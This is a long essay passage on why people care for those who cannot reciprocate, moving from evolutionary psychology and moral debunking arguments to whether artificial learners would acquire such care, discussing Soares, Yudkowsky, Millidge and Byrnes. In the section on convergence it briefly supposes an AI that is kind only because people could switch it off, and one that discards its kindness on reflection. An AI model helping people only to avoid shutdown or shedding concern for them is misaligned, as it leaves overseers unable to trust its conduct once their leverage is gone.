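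Psychologists who look for adaptations accept that byproducts exist, but they want evidence for each one. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) write in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* that anyone who calls a trait a byproduct should generally name the adaptation it comes with and explain why the two go together. The navel easily meets this standard because it is what remains of the cord that fed the fetus. For care of those who cannot reciprocate, the proposed adaptation is parental care, and the proposed link is that strangers, disabled adults and pets can show the same cues as one's own young.

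An adaptation should also show *special design*, meaning that it solves a particular problem too efficiently, reliably and precisely to be an accident. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, add that a trait found in every member of a species may have such design. Care for non-reciprocators would therefore look like an adaptation if it had useful features that raising one's own young does not require. People's readiness to hold a baby whose mother is sitting beside them may be such a feature, and comparisons with chimpanzees test this indirectly. Nobody seems to have identified a comparable feature in care for pets or for adults disabled from birth, but researchers have hardly looked for one.

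Another test is whether a trait, on balance, helped its bearers survive and reproduce in past environments. A taste for fatty food probably helped our ancestors get enough calories, so it can be an adaptation even though it now makes people ill. To apply this test to care for those who cannot reciprocate, researchers would need estimates for ancestral conditions like those that Gorrell and colleagues made for squirrels. Sugiyama's figures on injury among the Shiwiar come closest, but they concern people who mostly recovered. Researchers have hardly begun to apply this test to adoption by strangers or to pet-keeping.

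A byproduct should also vary with the trait that produces it. Buss and colleagues do not propose this test, but their example of a light bulb, which gives off heat as a byproduct of light, suggests it. Turning up an old-fashioned bulb makes it brighter and hotter. Similarly, if tenderness towards strangers' babies and puppies is a byproduct of parental care, people with stronger parental feelings should show more of it, and whatever strengthens one should strengthen the other.

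The evidence that care for those who cannot reciprocate is a side effect of parental care is partial. In rats, the same brain area supports care for a mother's own pups and for unrelated ones. Childless people with stronger parental inclinations form better impressions of baby-faced men. But American pet owners without children were more attached to their pets than parents were, perhaps because parents have less time for animals. A correlation between parental feeling and tenderness towards pets would not be enough, since a warm person may be warm to everyone. That tenderness would have to correlate more strongly with parental feeling than with, say, affection for friends. A twin study could also test whether the same genetic differences affect both parental feeling and tenderness towards pets.

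Even a clear result would not show whether selection later favored the byproduct for a new function. Feathers may have evolved for warmth before selection adapted them for flight, a change of function that biologists call *exaptation*. Attraction to infants would have a similar history if it first made females better mothers and then made people better helpers in a shared camp.

People can also find new uses for a trait without selection playing a part. Buss and colleagues give the example of tennis. The human hand did not evolve to hold a racket, so an explanation of tennis has to cover both how the hand evolved and why people want to play. Adoption agencies and animal shelters are new uses of this kind. Parental tenderness may make them possible, but people founded them for their own reasons.

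### Does kindness to strangers misfire in modern life?

*Extract 11* (Dawkins, 2011), a passage reprinted from *The God Delusion*, gives a general version of the side-effect explanation. Dawkins treats evolved urges as rules of thumb, which can misfire. Our ancestors lived in small bands, where nearly everyone they met was a relative or someone who could return a favour, so a general urge to be kind helped spread their genes. People in cities still have the urge, although they meet strangers every day.

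This is a *mismatch* explanation, in which a mechanism that suited past conditions has different effects because conditions have changed. Dawkins compares kindness to sexual desire, which does not weaken when a couple know that it evolved for reproduction and that the woman is on the pill. He thinks adoption resembles a warbler feeding a cuckoo even more closely than kindness in general does. He welcomes such misfires, calling them "blessed, precious mistakes".

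In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), the economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reject mismatch as an explanation of *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour at one's own expense, even among strangers who will never meet again. They illustrate it with an anonymous game that two people play once. The first player chooses whether to cooperate, and the second sees that choice before making their own. If both cooperate, they get 5 each, and if neither does, they get 2 each. If only the first cooperates, the second gets 7 and the first gets nothing. A selfish second player would always take the 7, but in slightly more complicated versions of the game, 40 to 60% of second players typically return the first player's cooperation.

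These people quickly adjust to whether they expect to meet again. If they were following a rule suited to village life, they should behave much the same either way. In one experiment, participants could pay into a shared fund and punish those who did not. They contributed 95% of their money when they stayed with the same group, but only 60 to 70% when they met new people each time. They also understood the rules of such one-shot experiments. When researchers asked 120 participants afterwards, 96% said they had believed they would meet new people in every round and remain anonymous.

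Fehr and Henrich also doubted that our ancestors rarely met strangers. Among the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari, an adult with grown children had about 24 trading partners, spread over an area where he or she could easily meet more than a thousand people. During a drought in 1952, seven groups gathered at a waterhole that many of them had not used in living memory. Aboriginal groups in Australia had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp and usually killed those who did not perform them.

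If such meetings were common, selection should have favoured people who could tell when cooperation was worthwhile. Suppose two selfish players play the game above repeatedly, now choosing at the same time, and each permanently stops cooperating once the other has cheated. A player who cheats gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. People who could recognise that a 20% chance is too low should also be able to recognise that a zero chance is too low.

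One explanation for helping people who seem unable to reciprocate is that our ancestors could never be sure there was no chance of repayment. *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) describes simulations in which agents had to decide whether to cooperate without knowing for certain whether they would meet again. A person may lose much more by cheating a potential long-term partner than by helping a stranger he never sees again. Suppose helping a stranger who never returns loses 1, a lasting partnership brings a net gain of 10, and four strangers in five never return. Helping all five loses 4 and gains 10, which is better than helping nobody.

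Krasnow and Delton (2016) report in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* that, in the vast majority of conditions tested, simulated agents evolved to cooperate even with partners they would never see again. The simulation left out reputation and competition between groups, so neither could have produced the result. Delton and colleagues call this generosity a "necessary byproduct" of selection for reciprocity. Unlike Dawkins's explanation, theirs does not require modern conditions, because occasionally helping someone who never reciprocated would have been part of the best available policy even among foragers who often met strangers.

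This does not fully answer Fehr and Henrich, since participants who have read the rules of an experiment know that they will not meet again. Krasnow and Delton reply that such certainty is as new as contraception, so evolved minds may not treat it as special. Fehr and Henrich had already complained that appeals to unconscious mechanisms are hard to refute, and they found it hard to see why such a mechanism would not respond to a promise of anonymity but would respond at once to a change in price. Another critic, Zefferman, concluded in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* that the model instead shows the benefits of a psychology for following norms. In a published commentary, Delton and Krasnow described Zefferman's work as an independent replication of their own result.

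This debate is about people who could repay. Like the insurance explanation, the model of Delton and colleagues does not explain why anyone would help someone who never could. The parental account relies on uncertainty about whether an infant is one's own, or at least a relative. Fehr and Henrich point out that parents easily favour their own children over others in the same household, so this uncertainty is often small. But a parent can favour its own child and still care for another, as the bonobo Marie did. Someone who cares for a puppy knows that it is not a relative.

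### Knowing that the puppy is not a child

If a dog owner's care is a misfire, it does not depend on a false belief. Some responses persist despite what people know. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, who gave people a piece of fudge and then offered them more of the same fudge, shaped either like a disc or like faeces. Most refused the faeces-shaped fudge, although they knew what it was made of. Fehr and Henrich were not impressed, and bet that people would eat it for a small sum such as $20. They are probably right, but a person who eats it for money may still feel disgusted.

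Tenderness towards a puppy could work in the same way. Knowing that the puppy is a dog does not stop the feeling, just as knowing about contraception does not stop desire. This is a good answer to the objection that people know better, but it explains the feeling more fully than it explains what people do about it. Someone who refuses the fudge may think her disgust is silly and try to overcome it, but few dog owners want to overcome their affection, and many arrange their lives around it.

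A response can be a misfire even if people endorse it, just as couples who use contraception endorse their sexual desire. Care that people deliberately extend to beings who do not prompt tenderness is harder to explain as a misfire, because a misfire needs a trigger, and here the usual cues are missing or the cues present discourage care. A woman who began by loving her dog may conclude that hens feel pain too and campaign against battery cages, without ever finding a hen appealing. Another person may give every month to a leprosy charity even though the photographs make him want to look away.

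An experiment could separate care based on tenderness from care based on principle by describing two animals that suffer equally but differ in how cute they are. People who act on tenderness should help the cuter one more, while people who act on principle should help both equally. Most people probably act on both. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, a name and a photograph greatly increased donations for a single child, though few donors would say that these make a child matter more.

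### Extending care through reasoning and institutions

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning extends concern beyond the limits set by evolution. He accepted that altruism began with kin selection and reciprocity, but argued that people then started to justify their conduct to one another. A man who wants more of the meat cannot persuade his companions just by saying that it is for him. He has to give a reason they could also accept, such as having made the kill. People who reason this way can see that their own interests do not count for more merely because they are theirs, and that the same is true of the interests of their family, their nation and finally their species. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which can take people further than they meant to go.

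On this view, someone's inability to repay is no reason to ignore his suffering. But a person could also be consistent by caring equally little about everyone, and some people follow moral arguments without being moved by them. A father can learn by reasoning that his neighbour's child suffers just as his own does. That will probably affect him more if he already wants his own child not to suffer, for the child's sake, and parental care could supply this motive.

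The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to social conditions. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they discuss *inclusive* moralities, which recognise people's moral standing whatever group they belong to and whether or not they can help or harm anyone, and which may also give standing to animals. They doubt that selection for cooperation within groups can explain such moralities, since it would favour keeping concern inside the group. They suggest that people's moral attitudes depend on the environment in which they develop. Infection, violence and scarcity make people wary of outsiders, while security, wealth and suitable institutions allow more inclusive attitudes to spread.

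This fits the finding that people sometimes respond to disability as if it were a sign of disease. If Buchanan and Powell are right, that kind of avoidance should be weaker where infections are rare. Their view also helps to explain changes that are too fast for genetic evolution. In rich countries, babies born with Down syndrome now live far longer than they did a century ago. Medicine made much of the difference, but people also had to decide that these children should be treated. The babies' faces and cries cannot explain the change, because they are much the same as they were. Herzog's evidence that societies differ in how they treat dogs raises a similar problem for explaining care for pets by such cues.

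Institutions can sustain care even when nobody feels tenderness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor aimed at another person's well-being. A care worker may wash a man she dislikes because she believes he has a right to be clean, and her parental feelings need not play any part.

It is less clear that a culture could have arrived at such a duty without any experience of parental care. Rules of fair exchange would not suggest it, but raising children is a familiar case in which one person's needs count even though he gives nothing in return. Parental care is therefore a plausible starting point, though this is hard to test because every known society raises children. Culture seems better at explaining how far care extends and why that changes. Parental tenderness may be almost enough to make adoptive parents devoted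 to a newborn, but care for the man with the burned face depends much more on other people's principles.

### Does its origin discredit the care?

Dawkins does not mean "misfiring" as a criticism, and a byproduct can be valuable. For example, Buss and colleagues report that Gould considered reading and writing to be byproducts of the large human brain.

A more serious argument concerns evidence. Philosophers call an argument *debunking* if it uses the origin of a belief to undermine the reasons for holding it. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street published influential versions in 2006 about morality as a whole. Applied to care for non-reciprocators, the argument would run as follows:

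1. People believe that a stranger's baby or a puppy matters mainly because they feel tender towards it.
2. This tenderness comes from a mechanism that selection shaped to keep the carer's own young alive.
3. The mechanism would produce the same tenderness whether or not the baby or puppy mattered morally.
4. The tenderness is therefore no evidence that they matter, and anyone who has no other evidence should be less confident that they do.

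The belief could be true even if the argument is sound. A thermometer stuck at 20°C may happen to be right, but reading it gives nobody a reason to think the temperature is 20°C. Experiments also give the third premise some support, since people respond warmly to toy pandas and to cars with enlarged headlights, neither of which can suffer.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A dog with a broken leg yelps when someone touches the leg, and its owner knows from her own experience that pain is bad for whoever feels it. These are reasons to help the dog whatever its face looks like. A sceptic could reply that selection also shaped our judgement that pain is bad. But that would equally undermine a mother's belief that her own child matters, and the common feeling that strangers matter less.

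Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that evolutionary debunking weakens the case for partiality more than the case for impartial concern. Selection can easily explain why people think their own relatives matter more. It would not have favoured the belief that everyone's good counts equally, so that belief is more likely to come from reason. The side-effect explanation weakens this contrast, because concern for strangers could have an evolutionary cause even if selection did not favour it. They could reply that spillover from parental care is uneven and depends on cues, whereas the principle that everyone counts equally applies to everyone regardless of cues.

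Street aimed her argument at philosophers who believe that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. She thinks that what is valuable depends on what people value. On her view, if an adoptive mother learns where her love came from and still endorses it, its origin is no reason for her to give it up.

The debunking argument is most convincing when applied to differences in tenderness. A raised inner brow or a high forehead is poor evidence of how much an animal suffers, and sick infants tend to look less cute although they need more help. Someone who learns why she feels more for a puppy than for a pig has good reason to distrust that preference, and she can correct it by caring more about the pig.

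## Would an artificial learner come to care in the same way

The most ambitious claim in the side-effect explanation is that a mind without our history would not care at all for those who cannot reciprocate. A woman who learns why she prefers puppies to pigs can extend her existing concern for puppies to pigs. A machine that learns from experience has no childhood or offspring and does not descend from anything that raised young, so it may have no such concern to extend.

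### What convergence would require

If care for those who cannot reciprocate were convergent without qualification, nearly all learners would acquire it, even with very different designs, rewards and surroundings. Kind behaviour alone would not show this. A system that helps people because they would otherwise switch it off has a reason to stop once they can no longer do so, and it never had a reason to help anyone too weak to switch it off. Better evidence would be learners that help others who have nothing to give them, and that keep helping after finding this out.

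A trait can also be convergent only under certain conditions. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies separately because they all swam fast, and we would not expect the same shape in animals that don't, such as snails. Parental care is another example of this *conditional convergence*. It depends on having young that survive much better if a parent guards or feeds them, but not on anything peculiar to our lineage, since it evolved separately in mammals, birds and several groups of fish, frogs and insects.

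An artificial learner has no young, and its training normally includes nothing equivalent. Even among mammals, ewes accept far fewer strangers' young than rats do. Another intelligent species with devoted parents might therefore feel nothing for strangers' infants, let alone for pets.

### Knowing about a need and being moved by it

Different kinds of learner probably converge on one ingredient of care, the ability to represent other minds. Many artificial systems learn by predicting what they will observe next, and what people do next depends on what they want, fear and lack. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, therefore expects any sufficiently powerful system of this kind to learn this ability. A system that represents a crying man as grieving will predict his behaviour better than one that treats his crying as a reflex.

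An agent can have a concept of grief without wanting to comfort anyone. Millidge's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the actions it expects to bring it the most reward. AIXI would model people's minds in great detail, but their distress would matter to it only as something it could exploit.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested the difference in simple simulated agents that learn by *reinforcement*, trying out actions and repeating those that bring reward. Each agent had an internal state to keep in balance, much as an animal has to keep itself fed. Agents that gained only from balancing their own state did not learn to help a partner, even when they could observe the partner's state directly. They did help when a change in the partner's state also changed their own. When agents had to infer the partner's state from outward expressions, they learned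 to help as they became better at reading those expressions.

The result is mostly predictable from the set-up, since an agent that gains nothing from its partner's recovery has no reason to work for it. But it does separate recognising needs from nurturance, and the two nearly always occur together in people. Batson put parental nurturance before the ability to recognise subtle needs in his account of human concern, and in these agents recognising needs did not lead to help without some equivalent of nurturance.

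### The case for contingency

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the hope that training would naturally make AI kind. Those who hold it point out that psychopaths have not replaced everyone else. Humans can often tell when someone is only pretending to care, and they avoid dealing with such people, so real concern for others benefits those who have it. By this argument, an AI that developed among other agents and gained by treating them well might acquire such concern too.

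Soares gave four reasons to doubt that an artificial learner would come to care in the same way. One is that kindness was useful to our ancestors, presumably because it helped them form alliances, but other traits could have served the same purpose. An agent can earn trust by adopting some of an ally's goals, but it could instead build a record of honesty or make its thinking easy for others to inspect.

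Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how far people adopt each other's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares expects these details to differ in a very different mind, with results that people might not recognise as kind. His third reason is that empathy may depend on a peculiarity of the human brain, which seems to represent other people with much the same machinery it uses to represent itself.

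The last reason is that an AI might reflect on its niceness and discard it. Soares imagines an AI that notices it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about distant people as well, or by discarding the niceness. Singer thought that people who noticed this sort of inconsistency in themselves had tended to widen their concern, but consistency alone does not favour widening it. One reply is that a mind which already values its concern for others will look for a solution that preserves it. A father who realises that he loves his children unequally does not usually decide to love none of them. This reply assumes that the AI has acquired the concern and also endorses it.

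The argument about alliances fits friends and neighbours better than infants, who have nothing to offer an ally. If kindness began with parental care, its function was to keep young alive. Soares's first reason could still apply, because a parent could in principle feel nothing for its young and feed them only because it had calculated how many descendants this would bring. No animal is known to do this, perhaps because a very simple brain can produce an urge to feed young but cannot make that calculation.

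### Aliens that know exactly who their relatives are

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in online material for their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Human Values Are Contingent*, which is part of that material, describes kindness as a "glorious accident". Its main example is that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, for example to tell who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own, similar brain as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that imagining being someone else was never fully separate from a person's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little.

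If Anyone Builds It's *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* expresses doubt that even evolved aliens would often be kind. Suppose that some aliens became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Selection might then have given them instincts that register one individual as sharing 50% of their ancestry and another as sharing 12.5%. They might form alliances based only on these figures or on explicit agreements, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone. The piece therefore includes our ancestors' limited ability to track relatedness among the accidents that plausibly made humans kind.

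The mother in the earlier example gave most of her care to other mothers' young only because she could not tell which infants were hers. Skill at mathematics alone would not let the aliens identify their own young. They would also need a sign of relatedness that they could perceive, and in Sheehan and Reeve's model of recognition, impostors gain by making such signs fail.

An alien that knew exactly how closely it was related to others could still care for some who cannot reciprocate. It would not care for an unrelated infant by mistake, but if it considered only relatedness, it would look after a profoundly disabled son as readily as its other children. It would abandon him only if it also responded to his chances of having children.

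Yudkowsky and Soares trace human care for outsiders to accidents of culture as well as biology. They think the Christian belief that God made all human beings helped end slavery, and they are not sure that people would have come to value everyone equally without a belief like it. Culture had these effects by acting on human brains, so they don't expect an AI to become kind merely because somebody raises it like a child. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such care is far less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI.

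### Modelling others on oneself

The mechanism in the story of the dropped rock is closer to the rival account, in which people model others on themselves, than to parental care. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces this idea, known as simulation theory, to Gordon's 1986 work. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions family love only as one of several feelings that merged into general goodwill.

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's settings to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a network does not start training with a humanlike brain to use as a template. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it cannot learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own.

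A learner that did use itself as a template could also get people wrong. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that see what others do but not what rewards they receive, and estimate those rewards with their own model. The estimate can be accurate if all the agents have the same reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each situation brings. If their reward functions differ, an agent estimates what it would receive in the other's place. People make similar mistakes, for example when a sociable host keeps introducing a shy guest to strangers.

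Parental care does not require the carer to use itself as a template for understanding another. A mother rat can retrieve a pup without imagining what it is like to be one. In one study, women felt more concern for a dog with a broken leg than for a student much like themselves with the same injury. A being very unlike us could therefore care about us, provided that something in it responded to our needs and motivated it to meet them. Closely resembling a human would not by itself give an AI that motivation.

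### Copying the design without the history

One reply to Soares is that evolutionary history stops mattering once we have the design it produced. Human care depends on how human brains work now. Someone who understood those workings could build something similar without repeating primate evolution, just as engineers can learn from a bird's wing without repeating the evolution of birds.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human arms need blood because that design was easy for evolution to build, but robot arms work well without it. This comparison is a good reason to expect that an AI will not become kind merely by becoming capable, but it does not rule out an engineer deliberately building kindness in.

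On this reply, then, care is contingent but reproducible. This weaker claim depends on knowledge that nobody yet has. Neuroscientists know roughly which brain regions support maternal behaviour in rats, but not how a person comes to care about a stranger she has read about. The mechanisms might also work only in a human body, or in a child who grows up slowly among other people.

### Empathy by default

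Millidge argues that feeling for others needs no special design, because it follows from an ordinary way of learning. The brain has relatively few basic kinds of reward and punishment, such as the pleasure of food and the unpleasantness of pain, but its model of the world distinguishes a vast number of situations. Nobody can try them all, so the brain has to predict the reward in new situations from its experience of old ones. It does this with a *learned reward model*, a predictor that experience can correct. An *innate drive* is instead a response fixed by the genome that itself produces reward or punishment.

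Suppose the brain represents a hug in much the same way whoever receives it. A separate concept for each case would require at least twice as much storage and twice as much experience to learn. If the reward model has learned that being hugged is pleasant, it will also predict some reward when somebody else gets a hug, because the two representations are similar. A learner whose basic rewards are all selfish would then mistakenly begin to value someone else's pleasure.

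On this account, empathy should vary by degree and be stronger towards those who resemble the learner. It might spread more widely in larger and more capable systems, although these could also learn finer distinctions. Above all, it should occur in any animal or machine with this architecture. Millidge cites rats that will not press a lever for food if this gives another rat a painful shock, and reports of elephants and dolphins nursing sick, unrelated companions.

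This evidence fits the parental explanation just as well, because mammals and most birds also raise their young. A better test would be to study an intelligent animal that learns from reward but never meets its offspring. Octopuses come close, since mothers generally die around the time their eggs hatch. The Kayla experiment is a problem for the prediction about similarity.

Millidge also suggests that psychopathy comes from a general fault in how people learn about reward, and that reduced empathy is one result. He notes that people with psychopathy often also take pathological risks, have blunted emotions and learn poorly from punishment, whereas someone who lacked only a separate empathy module might be normal in every other way. This is plausible, but a fault in an innate system for concern could produce many of the same problems if that system shared brain regions with reward learning.

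He accepts that selection has since strengthened empathy in some relationships, such as that between parent and child, and suppressed it towards rivals. But he thinks empathy came first and parental care drew on it, which is the reverse of the order Preston and Batson propose.

### Tofu, feta and a hug

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social instincts, says he thinks this kind of empathy would quickly disappear. He points out that an adult who likes tofu doesn't necessarily like feta, even though they look similar, because one taste is enough to tell them apart. He argues that eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also easy to tell apart, because only eating it gives you the taste or satisfies your hunger.

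A small calculation shows how such a mistake arises and disappears. Three features describe each situation: a hug takes place, the learner receives it, and someone else receives it. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a hug for the learner is (1, 1, 0), and it brings a reward of 1. A linear reward model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights of those present.

After the learner's own hug, the weights for "hug" and "self" must add up to 1, which many pairs of numbers do. Simple learning methods that start with all weights at zero settle on the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Someone else's hug is (1, 0, 1), so the model predicts a reward of 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. Millidge's argument relies on this spillover.

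But when the learner watches someone else's hug, it receives nothing. The weights for "hug" and "other" must now add up to 0, while those for "hug" and "self" must still add up to 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are 1/3 for "hug", 2/3 for "self" and −1/3 for "other". With these weights, the value of the learner's own hugs no longer spills over to other people's.

| Rewards the learner has experienced | Weights for hug, self and other | Predicted reward from its own hug | Predicted reward from another's hug |
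|---|---|---|---|
| Own hug brings 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Own hug brings 1, another's brings 0 | 1/3, 2/3, −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Own hug brings 1, an infant's brings 1 through an innate drive | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The correction is also fast. Suppose that after each hug the learner changes its weights just enough to remove the error for that hug. Watching one hug and then receiving one reduces the spillover from 1/2 to 1/8, and repeating both reduces it to 1/32. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he thinks this pleasure soon fades.

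The bottom row of the table shows the effect of an innate drive. Suppose the other person is an infant and seeing the infant comforted is itself rewarding. If the drive provides a reward of 1/2, the original prediction was correct, so there is no error and the weights don't change. If it provides 1, the learner comes to value the infant's hug as much as its own. In both cases, the learner continues to value the infant's comfort because it continues to be rewarded. The initial spillover is no longer needed, because the drive would have taught the learner to value the infant's comfort even if it had initially expected no reward.

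In the discussion below Millidge's essay, Byrnes raised the same objection, using chocolate as an example. Seeing someone else eat it might make a child expect a treat, but no treat follows, so the child should learn not to expect one. Millidge agreed that people often become less sensitive with repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy lasts, some mechanism in the brain provides real reward or punishment when the spillover occurs, perhaps depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge thereby concedes much of the dispute, because such a mechanism would function as an innate drive. The spillover could still have given evolution a starting point.

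Byrnes's argument is strongest for situations that a learner meets often, because each encounter provides a correction. It is weaker for rare situations and for systems that stop learning. People learn all their lives, but developers can train an AI and then stop updating it, and any spillover that training had not corrected would remain. An AI might keep some concern for others in this way, but only in situations that its training had hardly covered, where its behaviour is also hardest to predict.

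### How a drive could reach beyond its cues

The objection to Millidge is also a problem for innate drives. If a drive responds only to an infant's face or cry, learning should also remove any concern for a child the learner has merely read about. Yet people care about absent friends and distant strangers. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) explains this by *generalisation upstream of reward*, in which learning changes what triggers a drive as well as what the learner expects from it.

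His example is fear of spiders. The genome can build a rough detector for visible spiders, but not one for good reason to believe that a spider is behind the sofa. If the detector were the only source of punishment, a person could feel better by closing her eyes, and she would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Instead, another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's response, and those thoughts can then trigger the response. The punishment is real even when no spider is visible, so the reward model has no error to correct.

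Experience may not always correct this other predictor. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that such predictors learn mainly while a person is paying attention to what she senses, and little or nothing while she is imagining or remembering. A daydream about a spider would therefore set off fear without teaching the brain that there was nothing to fear. He proposes that people have similar built-in detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, and that thinking of a person can set off the same responses as being with her.

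If humans also have a drive that responds to infants, it would help explain planned adoption, because the thought of a baby could produce some of the same reward as the sight of one. It would also explain how a letter about someone's pain could move its reader. But the proposal fits these cases easily, partly because almost any thought might become linked to a drive. To test it, researchers would need to predict which thoughts become linked.

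Byrnes describes mistakes in sympathy as false positives and false negatives. He judges sympathy by whether the other being's welfare matters, whereas the acceptance and rejection errors of parents depend on whether helping spreads the carer's genes. In terms of selection, caring for a cuckoo chick and caring for a stranger's baby are both errors. Morally, tenderness towards the baby is not an error, but trying to improve the life of a teddy bear is a false positive.

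False negatives can occur when an observer does not notice another person, sees him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believes he is doing well. They can also occur when she does not react to him as a person, for example because she is looking at his deformities instead of his face. This offers another explanation of why people avoid the man with the burned face, besides the fear of infection that Park and colleagues proposed.

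Sympathy can lead someone to ignore another person's suffering, because the suffering is unpleasant to watch and she can relieve her own discomfort either by helping or by looking away. Byrnes thinks that people often keep paying attention because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, and because anxiety makes suffering hard to ignore. Someone who cares for a disabled relative for decades has many opportunities to look away, so an account of her care has to explain why she doesn't.

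Byrnes calls his proposed circuits hypotheses. He suggests where in the brain they might be, but nobody has identified the neurons that would form them. There is better evidence that another animal's reward can work like one's own. Once a rat knows that one signal predicts food, it normally learns little about a second signal presented with the first. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports that rats learned about the second signal when it came with a reward for a partner. The finding doesn't show whether the rats' interest in the partner's reward was innate.

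His theory also departs from the parental account by separating sympathy from care for children. He describes the drive behind sympathy as responding mainly to friends and people one admires. In the discussion below his earlier essay, he attributes care for children to separate innate drives and notes that mice have particular hormones and groups of cells for parental care. If he is right, a person who looks after a disabled friend may be acting on a drive that never depended on raising young.

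### Concern that outlasted its rewards

The psychologists Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel investigated whether people can learn to care about someone because that person's happiness has brought them rewards. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in Psychological Science in 2025, reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary good and bad events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether they had gained or lost. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants and losses for others.

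Participants who had been rewarded when the character was happy later reported more empathy for it in new situations, even when no rewards were involved, according to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*. In the final experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Choosing a card it liked sometimes reduced their own points. Those who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

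These results support the idea that ordinary learning can attach value to another's state of mind, but they do not show that this happens by default in Millidge's sense. The researchers had arranged for the character's pleasure to predict the participants' own, and the participants correctly learned this link rather than confusing the two.

Their continued concern is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's claim that a desire soon disappears once it stops predicting reward. If the counter had only vanished from the screen, their concern would not contradict him, because participants would never have seen the character's happiness go unrewarded. The gift cards are a stronger challenge, because pleasing the character sometimes left participants worse off. But the sums were small, and *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training* (2025) notes that researchers do not yet know how long the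 effect lasts.

Byrnes could also reply that the participants already had human social drives. Gaining from the character's happiness might have led them to see it as a friend, and an innate drive to sympathise with friends would then have sustained their concern without further reward. The experiments cannot rule this out, because all the participants had these drives.

*Connected in bad times and in good times* (Saulin, Ting and colleagues, 2024) offers a clue to how concern can last. Women watched another person receive painful stimulation, often in the first part of the experiment and seldom in the second. They came to feel closer to her, and still felt closer after the pain became rare. In the researchers' model, seeing pain created the closeness and seeing relief from pain then maintained it. A control study of reciprocity did not show the same shift. If the model is right, the closeness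 lasted because a new learning signal replaced the old one. This is closer to Byrnes's account than to the idea that learned concern resists correction.

Childhood might work like a much longer version of the cartoon experiment. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that young children depend so heavily on others that other people's well-being often predicts their own, and that children could learn kindness from this. Byrnes answered that people readily drop habits that no longer suit their circumstances. They start driving once they are old enough, and they don't keep wearing winter coats in the tropics. He thinks kindness survives because some innate drive continues to reward it.

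Neither side has tested whether learned concern extends to someone who has never benefited the learner, which is the step that matters most for non-reciprocators. The participants came to care about a character whose happiness had benefited them, and they continued to care about that character in new situations. A profoundly disabled stranger has never benefited them. An experiment could train people with one character and then introduce a second whose happiness had never benefited them. If they cared about the second character too, then concern learned from those who reciprocate could extend to those who cannot.

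Researchers could run the same experiment with artificial agents, which have no drive towards infants or friends unless someone gives them one. An agent would at first gain from another's welfare, then stop gaining but keep learning. A simple reward model like the one in the hug example would lose its concern within a few rounds. If agents with many different designs kept helping, and also helped others who had never been able to benefit them, that would be evidence for convergence that no study of humans can provide.

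## Care inherited from human text or built in by design

Experiments on simple artificial agents could show whether care arises without human social drives. The best-known AI systems are poor subjects for such experiments because they learn from people. A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Its developers then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it gives more answers that people prefer.

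People have written a lot about caring for those who cannot reciprocate, from advice for new parents to obituaries for dogs. A system that predicts such writing well will produce a kind reply to someone whose dog has died, even if nothing in it works like the mechanisms that led people to write kindly. The model may therefore copy the results of human care without copying their cause, which is a third possibility besides spillover from a learner's own rewards and convergence from independent starting points.

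### Copying is not convergence

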